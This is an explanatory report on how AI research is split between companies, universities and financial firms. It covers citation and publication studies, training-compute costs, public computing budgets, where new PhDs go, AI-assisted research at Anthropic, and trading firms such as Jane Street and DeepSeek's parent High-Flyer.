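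Most other studies also show that companies have an advantage in citations. Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, used a much broader collection that included journals and smaller conferences, and found that papers with at least one company author received significantly more citations. This group includes joint papers, which were the most cited in Liang and colleagues' data, so the finding is weaker evidence about papers that companies write alone.

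According to Färber and Tampakis, an earlier study by Hartmann and Henkel instead found company and academic papers to be of comparable quality, based on 15,000 papers from five AI conferences between 2004 and 2016. Färber and Tampakis suggest that citation patterns may have changed since then. This is plausible, because Hagendorff and Meding found higher median citations for company papers at three leading machine learning conferences between 2015 and 2019.

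Citations measure how much attention other researchers pay to a paper, and quality is only one reason for that attention. Hagendorff and Meding also found that academic papers took up fashionable topics about two years later than company papers, and an early paper on a popular topic has more chances to be cited. Färber and Tampakis found that papers with company authors received considerably more attention in the news and on social media, so companies' reputations may account for some of their citations. Liang and colleagues report that company teams cite other company papers unusually often, while academic teams cite both groups more evenly.

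### Preprints since ChatGPT

Liang and colleagues' papers all predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) covers the following years using about 127,000 preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. The preprints come from the AI category of arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. The yearly number in the collection rose from 12,520 in 2021 to 44,832 in 2025.

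Universities still contributed the most papers, so the rise of large language models has not pushed academics out of open AI research, at least by volume. Maganur and Kejriwal also found that universities and companies worked together much less in every major subfield than they would if authors chose their partners at random. For example, if a fifth of all authors worked for companies, the rest worked for universities, and every paper had two authors, random pairing would give 32 percent of papers one author from each.

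Papers that mix academics and company researchers can be rarer than chance would predict and still make up most of the papers with company authors. Academics so outnumber company researchers that random pairing would give most company researchers an academic partner. The rarity of mixed papers is therefore consistent with Houssard's finding that company researchers appeared mostly in mixed teams in a sample of papers with published code.

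Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to label each paper academic, industry, mixed or unknown, based on its listed authors and affiliations. They tested three models on 100 human-verified records, and the models labelled between 86 and 91 percent correctly. An error rate of around one in ten is a serious problem for small categories, since industry's share of AI publications in Stanford HAI's data is only 11.5 percent. The researchers then used authors' email domains to classify papers the model had been unable to label. The scheme has no category for governments or nonprofits, so papers from state institutes must be given one of the four labels.

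Even complete records of authors' employers would leave out some company influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites an earlier finding that 59 percent of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. An author's employer is also a weaker guide to the content of research than it once was. In *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) compared the methods, datasets and wording of papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022 and found that university and company research had become more alike.

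### Financial firms in the counts

None of these counts has a category for finance. Färber and Tampakis used a more detailed database, which has separate categories for healthcare organisations and archives, but it defines a company as any private for-profit business.

None of the 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025 is a bank, hedge fund, trading firm or asset manager. Two have close connections to finance. DeepSeek, with four models, grew out of a hedge fund, and Ant Group, with one, runs the payment service Alipay.

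OpenAlex lists authors' institutions, so a researcher could search the underlying records for banks and funds by name. This would give a minimum figure for what financial firms publish, but it would reveal little about the research they keep private, which may be most of their research. The existing figures therefore don't show whether trading firms do a large amount of general intelligence research.

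### Which count to use

The share of publications is the best figure for questions about open research, such as where most AI papers come from or how much of the field peer review could cover. National figures are better than the world total for questions about the countries with the largest developers. Preprint data is more recent but less reliably labeled.

The list of most-cited papers better shows whose published ideas other researchers use. Including joint papers gives a better measure of companies' influence on that list, because the industry-only figure of six leaves out most of the papers that Google, Microsoft and the other companies contributed to. Liang and colleagues' study is more useful than any of the yearly totals for comparing the character of university and company research, although its data end in 2020.

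The model count comes closest to showing who builds general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Anthropic and xAI, which all develop large general-purpose models, together had 57 credits among the 102 notable models of 2025. The count is only approximate, because a specialised model can qualify by setting a record on a narrow test, and a small university model counts as much as a frontier model that required thousands of times as much computing power.

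## Computing power, money and researchers

Research on large AI models moved into companies mainly because they could buy far more computing power than universities could. Training a model with 32 billion parameters costs a few million dollars, which a well-funded nonprofit can afford, but training a frontier model at the same prices costs hundreds of millions. The US federal government spent about $5.9 billion on AI in 2024, divided among many projects, while four technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada also go to industry, although the share fell from 77 percent in 2022 to 65 percent in 2024.

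### The cost of training a model

A common approximation for the computing needed to train a language model is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a technical report on a family of language models, credits the formula to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

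For a model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Many developers use Nvidia's H100 chip for training. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, one H100 would need roughly 800,000 hours. A thousand of them would finish in a little over a month. At $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost $1.6 million.

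The $2 rate comes from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a model of almost exactly this size at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. The team used a cluster of 1,024 H100s for about 56 days, or 1.38 million chip-hours. At the $2 rate, that comes to $2.75 million, considerably more than the formula suggests.

Lost speed accounts for part of the difference. The main phase of training, on 5.5 trillion tokens, took about 980,000 chip-hours, while the formula predicts about 730,000. Crashes and other engineering problems limited the chips to an average of about 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Post-training, which teaches a model to reason and follow instructions, took another nine days because the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

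Even the higher figure covers only one run of a method the team had already worked out, and leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the same $2.75 million for the improved Olmo 3.1, but Ettinger and colleagues trained the 3.1 versions after the 56 days, so those versions must have cost more.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a frontier model released in 2025. That is more than 400 times the figure in the worked example. Epoch AI bases such estimates on the hardware and how long it ran, or on the size of the model and its training data. If neither is available, it can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known.

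| Training run | Training compute | H100-hours | Computing cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | About 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 350 million | $700 million |

The cost estimate for Grok 4 is rough because xAI has its own data centre and outsiders don't know how efficiently its chips ran. If the estimate is off by up to a factor of two, the actual cost would be between about $350 million and $1.4 billion.

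More computing does not always produce a proportionally better model. According to Stanford HAI, careful selection of training data helped Olmo 3.1 Think 32B match Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. *Olmo 3* reports that the model beat Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on a 2025 mathematics competition, 78 percent to 71 percent, but trailed it on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, 57.5 percent to 67.3 percent. Qwen 3 is the same size but was trained on about six times as many tokens, which may explain its wider knowledge.

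Adapting an existing model is much cheaper. Singapore's SEA-LION project took a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on 200 billion tokens to improve its Southeast Asian languages. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, this took about 76,000 GPU-hours on H100s and the newer H200s, less than a tenth of the GPU-hours in the worked example. A group with a small budget therefore has a strong reason to start from a model that a company has released.

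Chesterman and Loy list data, computing power and talent as advantages of private firms. The advantage in data seems to be the smallest of the three for public text. The Olmo team assembled about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and academic papers, and released the collection for others to use. Companies have a clearer advantage in records of how people use their products, which outsiders cannot collect.

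### The gap between companies and universities

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) traced the effect on universities up to 2022. They report that the computing used to train machine learning models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If a fixed budget bought twice as much computing every two years, a research group would have needed about 2.8 times as much money each year as the year before to keep up.

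Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing compared with other models of the same period. They left out models that were notable only because many people used them, since including those would have favoured companies. Academic groups built about 65 percent of the high-computing models in the early 2010s, but only about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers built about 81 percent in 2022. Companies also dominate today's counts of all notable models, including small ones.

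The gap was widest for large models trained on unlabelled data, which include language models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. The largest academic model of this kind, ProtT5-XXL, was designed for proteins. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1 percent of the computing power used for the largest company model.

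Money was only one reason academics' share fell. Running thousands of chips together requires specialist staff to divide up the work and deal with failures, while PhD students often work alone or in small teams. Several leading company laboratories belong to cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or work in partnership with them, and get computing free or at a discount. Academics also study a wider range of topics, many of which don't need large machines, so part of the fall may reflect choice.

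China is a partial exception, because Chinese research organisations built many of the large models that came from outside industry. Besiroglu and colleagues point to government-sponsored laboratories, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which gave researchers unusually generous funding and computing power. This suggests that public institutions can train large models if a government pays for the equipment.

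The gap was smaller in ordinary research papers. In a sample from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, teams with company researchers reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Around 30 percent of company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, while others were equipped much like academics. These figures are less certain than the counts of models, because the computing used for training could be worked out for only 109 models from the 519 papers sampled.

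The shift towards companies also affected how much of the research others could check. Among 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, all-academic teams released their code about 81 percent of the time. The rate for all-company teams, estimated with a statistical model, was about 49 percent.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines papers about foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The researchers searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and identified 5,889 about foundation models. (The abstract gives 6,517, which seems to include about 600 rejected or withdrawn papers.) Foundation model papers rose from 2 percent of accepted papers in 2022 to 35 percent in 2024. The researchers used a language model to extract hardware details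 from each paper, and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

Academics were the senior authors on 4,851 of the papers, and company researchers on 1,425. Google and Microsoft each produced more papers than any single university. The median accepted paper used only four graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers of them.

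Academic and company papers did not differ significantly in the number of GPUs they used or in the GPUs' combined speed. Institutions with more total computing speed tended to publish more papers and receive more citations, and companies dominated the top of the range. The number of GPUs alone was less strongly correlated with papers and citations. These are correlations, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that reputation, networks and other resources probably contribute to them.

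Only about 17 percent of papers reported the number of GPUs used, and many of those understated it. For 140 papers, the researchers compared the published figure with the author's own answer. In 46 percent of cases the author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15 percent fewer. Some authors explained that they had run experiments that did not appear in the final paper.

There is also little evidence that using more computing power gets a paper accepted. Of the eight conferences, only ICLR publishes its rejected papers. These used somewhat less computing power on average than the accepted papers, but the two groups were very similar overall.

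The two studies' results differ because they cover different kinds of work. Besiroglu and colleagues chose the models that needed the most computing. Most of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected test or adapt existing models. Of these collected papers, 49 percent are about running trained models, 36 percent about post-training, and only 13 percent about the first and most expensive phase of training. Researchers used Meta's Llama models most often. Academics lead most of the published research on foundation models, but much of it depends on a company having trained the model first.

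Scientists in other fields also use much smaller models than developers build. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined about 522,000 papers that cited at least one of 1,629 foundation models. In 2015 the average model scientists used was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one scientists used.

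Trišović and colleagues suggest that scientists avoid large models because of their cost and technical demands. Some scientists may not need them, because 62 percent of use involved vision models, and a small vision model may be enough to sort microscope images. Since 2019, 78 percent of the models scientists adopted have had open weights. Much scientific work therefore depends on what developers choose to release.

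### Company spending and public budgets

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. The totals cover buildings and equipment for all of the companies' businesses, including the cloud services they sell, so only part of the money supports AI research. The companies can recover much of the cost from customers. Developers without a large existing business depend more on investors, including investment funds.

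Public research budgets are far smaller. Stanford HAI estimates that the US federal government spent about $20.5 billion on AI from 2013 to 2024. About $5.9 billion of this was spent in 2024, including $5.05 billion in grants and $0.69 billion in contracts. The four companies' capital spending in 2025 was about 70 times the federal total for 2024. Even if only a twentieth of it had gone on computing for research, that would have been more than three times the 2024 federal total.

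How governments divide the money also matters. The federal grants of 2024 could together have paid for about seven training runs on the scale of Grok 4 if they had paid for nothing else. But the median grant since 2013 was about $304,000. At $2 an hour, that would buy about 152,000 hours on an H100, less than a fifth of what the worked example requires, and leave nothing for salaries. Small grants support a wide range of projects, but none can pay for even a medium-sized model on its own.

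There are no comparable figures for Europe. Stanford HAI's European data includes public contracts but not grants, and some entries give the maximum value of an agreement instead of the amount spent. In China, public money often goes directly to companies. Stanford HAI estimates that government investment funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Public spending can therefore increase companies' lead over universities as well as reduce it.

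Governments also run shared computing programmes for researchers:

- **United States.** The National AI Research Resource began in 2024 as a pilot. It gives researchers time on existing government machines and on computing that companies donate, so it has added little public capacity of its own.
- **United Kingdom.** The AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and a smaller machine in Cambridge with about 1,000 Intel chips.
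- **European Union.** The EuroHPC programme buys supercomputers jointly with member states. Its largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in 2025 with about 24,000 GH200 chips and serves many sciences besides AI.

Each GH200 contains a processor similar to the H100. At the speed assumed earlier, the whole of Isambard-AI could complete the worked example in about six days, but a run on the scale of Grok 4 would take more than seven years. JUPITER would need about 20 months for the same run. Many research groups share each machine, so neither could be used for one model for that long.

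The two machines together have about 29,400 of these chips. They account for less than 0.2 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

Governments are planning larger public machines. In 2025 the European Union announced "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and the British government promised to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. These are targets, and researchers cannot use the capacity yet.

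Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that the number of public or partly public AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from three in 2018 to 44 in 2025, while China had 85. A small cluster counts as much as JUPITER in these totals, so they can make public capacity look larger than it is.

Besiroglu and colleagues recommend using public computing for research that companies have little reason to do, such as work on safety, how models reach their answers, or neglected diseases. Existing public machines are better suited to such research than to competing with frontier developers. Many of these projects need access to a trained model and enough chips to run experiments on it, but not hundreds of millions of chip-hours.

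### Where researchers work

Researchers moved towards companies along with the computing power. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that about 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004 and almost 70 percent did in 2020. They also reported that companies were hiring eight times as many AI professors as in 2006. Losing a professor can harm a university more than losing a graduate, because professors train new researchers.

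Since 2022, new AI PhDs have shifted back towards universities. Stanford HAI's figures come from an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. The table shows where new AI PhDs went, leaving out those who were unemployed, self-employed or in other situations.

| First job | 2010 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 (49%) | 153 (70%) | 280 (77%) | 288 (65%) |
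| Universities | 72 (47%) | 61 (28%) | 79 (22%) | 145 (33%) |
| Government | 6 (4%) | 5 (2%) | 3 (1%) | 9 (2%) |

Industry's share of graduates has fallen by 12 percentage points since 2022, although Stanford HAI's summary states that it "has stayed flat". The number of graduates going to industry barely changed while the total grew, and universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates.

Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. It does for new graduates, but the evidence covers only two years and a few dozen people a year. It also records only first jobs, and some graduates may take temporary university posts before joining companies. The survey doesn't explain the change. More graduates may have preferred universities, or companies may have had fewer openings. The figures also don't cover established professors, whose departures were a large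 part of the earlier concern.

The supply of researchers may become a bigger problem for American universities. More than half of the people who completed AI-related PhDs in the United States in 2024 were not US residents. Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged international enrolment. It also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. A shortage would affect companies too, but they can offer higher salaries.

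Computing power also influences where researchers work. Someone who wants to study how to train frontier models needs a very large computing cluster, and few employers have one. Universities can still attract people who want to choose their own topics or publish freely, especially if their research does not need much computing.

### AI systems that do research

AI systems that do research could make computing power matter even more. Human researchers take years to train, and a laboratory has to find and hire them. If AI systems could do the same work, a laboratory with enough chips could add researchers by running more copies. A company with a hundred times as much computing power as a university could then run far more of these systems, even if both employed the same number of people.

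Frontier developers can also use their best models before release and without paying another company's prices. If those models helped to build better ones, the developers could use the new models in their next round of research. Universities would have to wait until a developer released or sold access to a similar system.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At this level of autonomy, which Anthropic calls AL4, Claude leads the work under human supervision. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure because Anthropic was reporting on itself and used its own models to rate the work.

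Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. This is compatible with the 26 percent figure. If that figure is a share of research time, and Claude completes its share instantly while everything else takes as long as before, the research would take 74 percent of the original time and go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to remove half of the original time. The real effect could be smaller, because AI systems take time to do their work and people have to check it, or larger, if Claude also speeds up work that people still lead.

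Computing power for experiments may be another limit. An AI system might take an afternoon to suggest a hundred ways to improve a model, but someone still has to test them, and some tests require training new models. The systems doing the research would also need the same chips as the experiments. Faster research would increase the demand for computing power, which would again favour the companies that have the most of it.

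Smaller groups could also benefit. Besiroglu and colleagues identified a shortage of engineers as one reason universities fell behind. An AI system that writes and repairs software could do some of an engineer's work for much less than an engineer's salary. Chesterman and Loy argue that cheap AI tools could give researchers at poorly funded institutions abilities that only leading laboratories used to have. They add that many of these tools run on proprietary models. A university that relied on them could do more research, but a developer could raise the price or withdraw access.

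## Financial firms as researchers, founders and investors

Financial firms build AI models for their own trading, occasionally found laboratories that aim at general intelligence, and invest in outside AI companies. Most of their own models seem to forecast prices, which is not in itself general intelligence research. The clearest example of a financial firm's move into that research is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and lets anyone download its models. Some commentators expect a trading firm to build the first general AI in secret. Public evidence cannot rule this out, but the trading firms that describe their work say they use their computing power for specialised models.

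People often use "Wall Street" for all of these activities, so evidence of one can be mistaken for evidence of another. For example, a fund that owns shares in an AI company may not employ any AI researchers.

| Activity | Who does the research | Example | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research for the firm's own use | The firm's staff | Jane Street, a trading firm | Interviews, job advertisements and some computing contracts |
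| Founding a laboratory | The laboratory's staff | DeepSeek, from High-Flyer | Released models and technical reports |
| Investing | The staff of other companies | Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund | Some shareholdings |

### Scientists who moved into trading

Two of the best-known trading firms drew on computing research early. David Shaw was a computer science professor at Columbia University before joining Morgan Stanley, and he founded the hedge fund D. E. Shaw in 1988. Peter Brown and Robert Mercer worked on speech recognition and machine translation at IBM until 1993, when they joined Renaissance Technologies, a fund founded by the mathematician James Simons.

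The IBM group had treated language as a statistical problem, estimating how likely each word was given the words before it. Forecasting prices is similar because it also means finding weak patterns in a long, noisy sequence. According to Blockworks' financial newsletter *Trading toward AGI*, Renaissance began its run of high returns with an algorithm that spotted patterns better than anyone else's.

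Banks hired AI scientists too. Kelly (2007) profiled several in *Ultimate Money Machine* for Bloomberg Markets. Vasant Dhar, who had a doctorate in AI, founded a data-mining group at Morgan Stanley in the mid-1990s. Michael Kearns spent the 1990s at Bell Laboratories and joined Lehman Brothers as a consultant in 2002 while teaching at the University of Pennsylvania. A handful of PhDs did most of the programming for him.

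Kearns hoped that computers would one day mimic human brains and understand emotions, but the one Lehman project he described was much narrower. A bank that buys a large block of shares at once pushes up the price, so it has to decide how much to buy now and how much later. Kearns's team gave a program data on past bids, offers and orders. The program learned to carry out orders more cheaply by working backwards through possible trades to find the best choice at each moment. Neither Kearns nor Lehman would discuss how the firm used computers to trade, saying that the firm would lose its competitive advantage if they did.

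Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI, also went into trading. His company Aidyia ran an automated fund in Hong Kong that traded US shares. "If we all die, it would keep trading," he said, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Rise of the Artificially Intelligent Hedge Fund* (2016). He reported a 2 percent return on the first day, but one day is far too short to test a trading system.

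Aidyia's methods included evolutionary computation, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Will AI Revolutionize Wall Street?*. Such a program generates many candidate rules, tests them, keeps the best and builds new rules from those. The method can work in many domains, but the accounts of Aidyia describe only trading. Some experts told the magazine that AI funds used technology not very different from older trading algorithms. The article reports that half the companies recruiting at one academic AI conference were financial firms, a marked change from previous years.

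### What trading firms build for themselves

By late 2023 several hedge funds had hired senior researchers from technology companies. Chan (2023) profiled 11 of the people in charge in *How 9 hedge funds including Bridgewater, Millennium and AQR are thinking*. Mike Schuster spent 12 years at Google, where he worked on the Google Brain team, before he joined Two Sigma. Li Deng had been a chief scientist of AI at Microsoft and had published more than 350 academic papers. He told Chan that he left for Wall Street partly because he was a researcher at heart.

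Chan could find the size of only some of the firms' AI teams, and those were small. Deng's group at Vatic Investments had five AI experts, Man Group's team had seven people, and Balyasny expected to have about six. Two Sigma declined to give a figure. Much of the work was applying other companies' models. About 40 percent of Man Group's staff used ManGPT, a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Bridgewater, which Chan calls the world's largest hedge fund, set up a group called AIA Labs to use machine learning to replicate everything the fund does, including predicting events, forming investment theories and making trades. Doing all of this would require wide knowledge of the world, so the project comes closer to general intelligence research than most. Bridgewater's executives would not give specifics, so outsiders could not tell how much of the system was new and how much relied on existing models.

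The best public evidence from 2026 concerns Jane Street. In April it committed about $6 billion to rent computing from CoreWeave, a company that runs data centres for AI (CoreWeave, 2026). Jane Street also has its own equipment, and its *A look inside our newest data center* describes a site in Texas with 4,032 GPUs in 56 racks.

Ron Minsky, who co-leads the firm's technology group, explained the purpose in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. songkwwwwwww, in *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, a blog summary of the interview, reports that one of the most basic tasks is to predict an asset's fair value. Jane Street combines several models that work at different speeds:

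- **Under 100 nanoseconds.** Programmable chips attached directly to the network make the decision. There is time only for a very simple model.
- **Microseconds to milliseconds.** Ordinary processors, programmable chips and GPUs share the work, and the models are more complex.
- **Hours to days.** Large models on GPUs make the best prediction they can, and the computers can be far from the exchange.

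Jane Street builds many specialised models, each suited to particular streams of financial data. Minsky contrasted this with AI laboratories that train one general model for every task. The specialised models tend to be smaller than general ones, though Jane Street trains them on very large amounts of data.

Blockworks calls these systems "LLMs", short for large language models, and reports that Hudson River Trading, another trading firm, trains its own in a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain. The label is probably imprecise, because a model can share the design of a language model but learn from prices and orders instead of text. Such a model could not hold a conversation or write software. The newsletter also reports that the firms train their own models because general models from OpenAI and Anthropic are not good enough at predicting short-term prices.

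Some of the work around these price models may still count as general intelligence research. Jane Street recruits people with experience training language models, and it wants to design new kinds of neural network. It also has a new team that uses mathematical proofs to check whether software is correct, including software written by AI. Advances in any of these areas could help build general AI if Jane Street published them or its staff took them to other employers.

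### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek began with a hedge fund's computers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, started trading with two university classmates during the global financial crisis, and they later founded High-Flyer, which uses mathematical models to choose investments. In March 2020 the fund switched on Firefly One, a computing cluster with more than a thousand GPUs that cost over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million, according to crossingriver, in *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round*. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*, reports that Liang started buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021. The United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China the following year.

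High-Flyer announced DeepSeek in April 2023. The laboratory grew out of the fund's AI research unit, and Liang has said that High-Flyer's research budget paid for its work. Crossingriver, a newsletter, attributes three rules to him from this period: no fundraising, no stock market listing and no commercialisation. High-Flyer's funding made these rules possible, because DeepSeek did not have to persuade investors that its research would soon make money.

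High-Flyer could continue to provide large sums. The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) reports that the fund managed more than 70 billion yuan (roughly $10 billion) and returned 56.6 percent on average in 2025. One investment director estimated that this could have brought High-Flyer over $700 million in revenue. That is far more than the reported budget of less than $6 million for the model that made DeepSeek famous, though some rivals doubt that figure and it probably covers only the final training run. But High-Flyer's estimated revenue is about the same as the estimated computing cost of one training run on the scale of Grok 4, so even after an exceptional year, the fund could not have paid for a frontier laboratory for long.

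DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in 2026. It raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang himself, according to Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest outside backers. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) reports that the company has since raised more and is preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027. At least two of the three early rules have therefore lapsed or are about to, and DeepSeek also sells access to its models.

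Press reports disagree about who owned DeepSeek before this. Fortune (2026) describes High-Flyer as the owner. Caproasia's *China $20 Billion AI Startup DeepSeek Co-Founder Liang Wenfeng Increased Share Capital* (2026) reports that in April Liang personally held 34 percent and a partnership in Ningbo held the other 66 percent. The article puts his total stake at 84.3 percent, which implies that he owned about three quarters of the partnership. After the later fundraising, his stake was 67.4 percent. Liang also holds a majority of High-Flyer, so the fund and the laboratory seem to be more accurately described as two companies with the same controlling owner.

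Liang told investors that DeepSeek would continue to pursue AGI and develop open-source technology, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. One of Jiang and Chen's sources recalled him saying that DeepSeek was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent. These accounts come from unnamed people at private meetings, and a founder raising money has a reason to sound ambitious. But DeepSeek's three years of building general-purpose models support them.

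DeepSeek is also unusually open for a company that came out of a hedge fund. It released the weights of V3 and R1, the models that brought it worldwide attention, and described in technical reports how it trained them. Nature published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in 2025. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which runs on Huawei chips and was then the largest open-weight model, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). DeepSeek does not publish its training data, so its models are open-weight but not fully open.

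DeepSeek is strong evidence that a trading firm can start a general AI laboratory, but weaker evidence about trading firms in general, because much depended on one founder who controlled the fund and wanted to do the research. Ant Group also builds large general-purpose models, but it is a payments company that grew out of Alibaba, not a trading firm.

### Investing in other companies

Some funds bet on AGI without trying to build it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay predicting that AGI would come soon and then started a hedge fund based on that view. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old’s $1.5 billion hedge fund* (Goldman, 2025). One of its investors recalled Aschenbrenner arguing that the only way to profit fully from AGI was through the world's most liquid markets.

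Such a fund may have little effect on research. When it buys existing shares on a stock exchange, the money goes to the seller, not the company, though a higher share price can help the company raise money later. Buying new shares from a laboratory has a more direct effect, because the laboratory can spend the money on staff and chips.

When Jane Street signed its agreement to rent computing from CoreWeave, it also bought a $1 billion stake in the company, which made it one of CoreWeave's five largest shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Jane Street commits $6 billion to CoreWeave* (2026). CoreWeave also rents computing to OpenAI and Meta, so a trading firm that invests in it can profit from the growth of general AI without hiring anyone to work on it.

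The size of an investment is also a poor guide to an investor's influence. Most of DeepSeek's outside backers had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, accept a five-year lock-up and give up voting rights. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* attributes these terms to a report by The Information that Reuters could not immediately verify, though Mint's sources described a similar arrangement. The exception was a Chinese state fund, which invested only about $150 million but did so directly and kept its voting rights.

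### The argument that a trading firm will get there first

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, made an early version of the argument in two talks in 2011. At the Singularity Summit in October, he suggested that a global, human-level AI could emerge from quantitative finance and high-frequency trading, and might already have done so (*The future cometh*, 2011). In December, he told the Philosophical Society of Washington that the first superhuman AI would most likely come from quantitative finance or quantitative advertising. According to the minutes (PSW Science, *The 2,292nd Meeting of the Society*), he reasoned that both fields have a strong financial incentive to model human minds. Traders and advertisers both profit if they can predict what other people will buy.

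Discussions of AI in finance sometimes also mention James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular warning about AI that appeared two years after the talks. According to the publisher's summary, AI makes most of the trades on Wall Street. This claim about automation does not imply that general AI will appear there first.

The full argument has four steps:

1. Better predictions earn a trading firm money at once, so it has a constant reason to improve its models.
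2. Almost anything can affect a price, so the best possible predictions would require general intelligence.
3. Trading firms have the researchers, data and money to build such a system.
4. A firm that succeeded would keep it secret, because its profits would fall if rivals had the same system.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, argued in March 2026 that the easiest way to make money quickly from a superhuman AI would be in financial markets, so the first laboratory to build one would keep it quiet. "Beats charging for API access," he wrote, referring to the fees that AI developers charge for using their models. gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), an AI-generated article, quotes the post. Unlike Wissner-Gross's argument about where people will build the first general AI, Mollick's concerns what its owners will do with it, so he could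 be right even if a technology company builds it.

### Does better forecasting lead to general intelligence?

Dhar told Kelly that markets were the ultimate AI laboratory, because "reality is the acid test". A trading firm can compare its forecasts with prices every day, while a company that sells a chatbot may struggle to tell whether a new version is better.

Luck has a large effect on the result of each trade. Suppose a model correctly predicts 51 percent of the time whether a price will rise or fall, which could be very profitable over many trades. In 10,000 independent trades it would be right about 5,100 times. A model that guessed at random would be right about 5,000 times, but about 2 percent of the time it would be right 5,100 times or more. The firm would therefore need around 10,000 trades to be fairly confident that the model worked at all, and many more to tell whether a new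 version was slightly better. By contrast, a laboratory that trains a model to solve mathematics problems can immediately check whether each answer is right.

Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads describes machine learning at the firm as work with little data, a lot of noise and frequent changes in how markets behave. The firm's largest datasets run to petabytes, or millions of gigabytes, but most of those data contain very little information about future prices, and a pattern from one period may disappear in the next. The firm's models get worse over time, so it has to keep retraining them.

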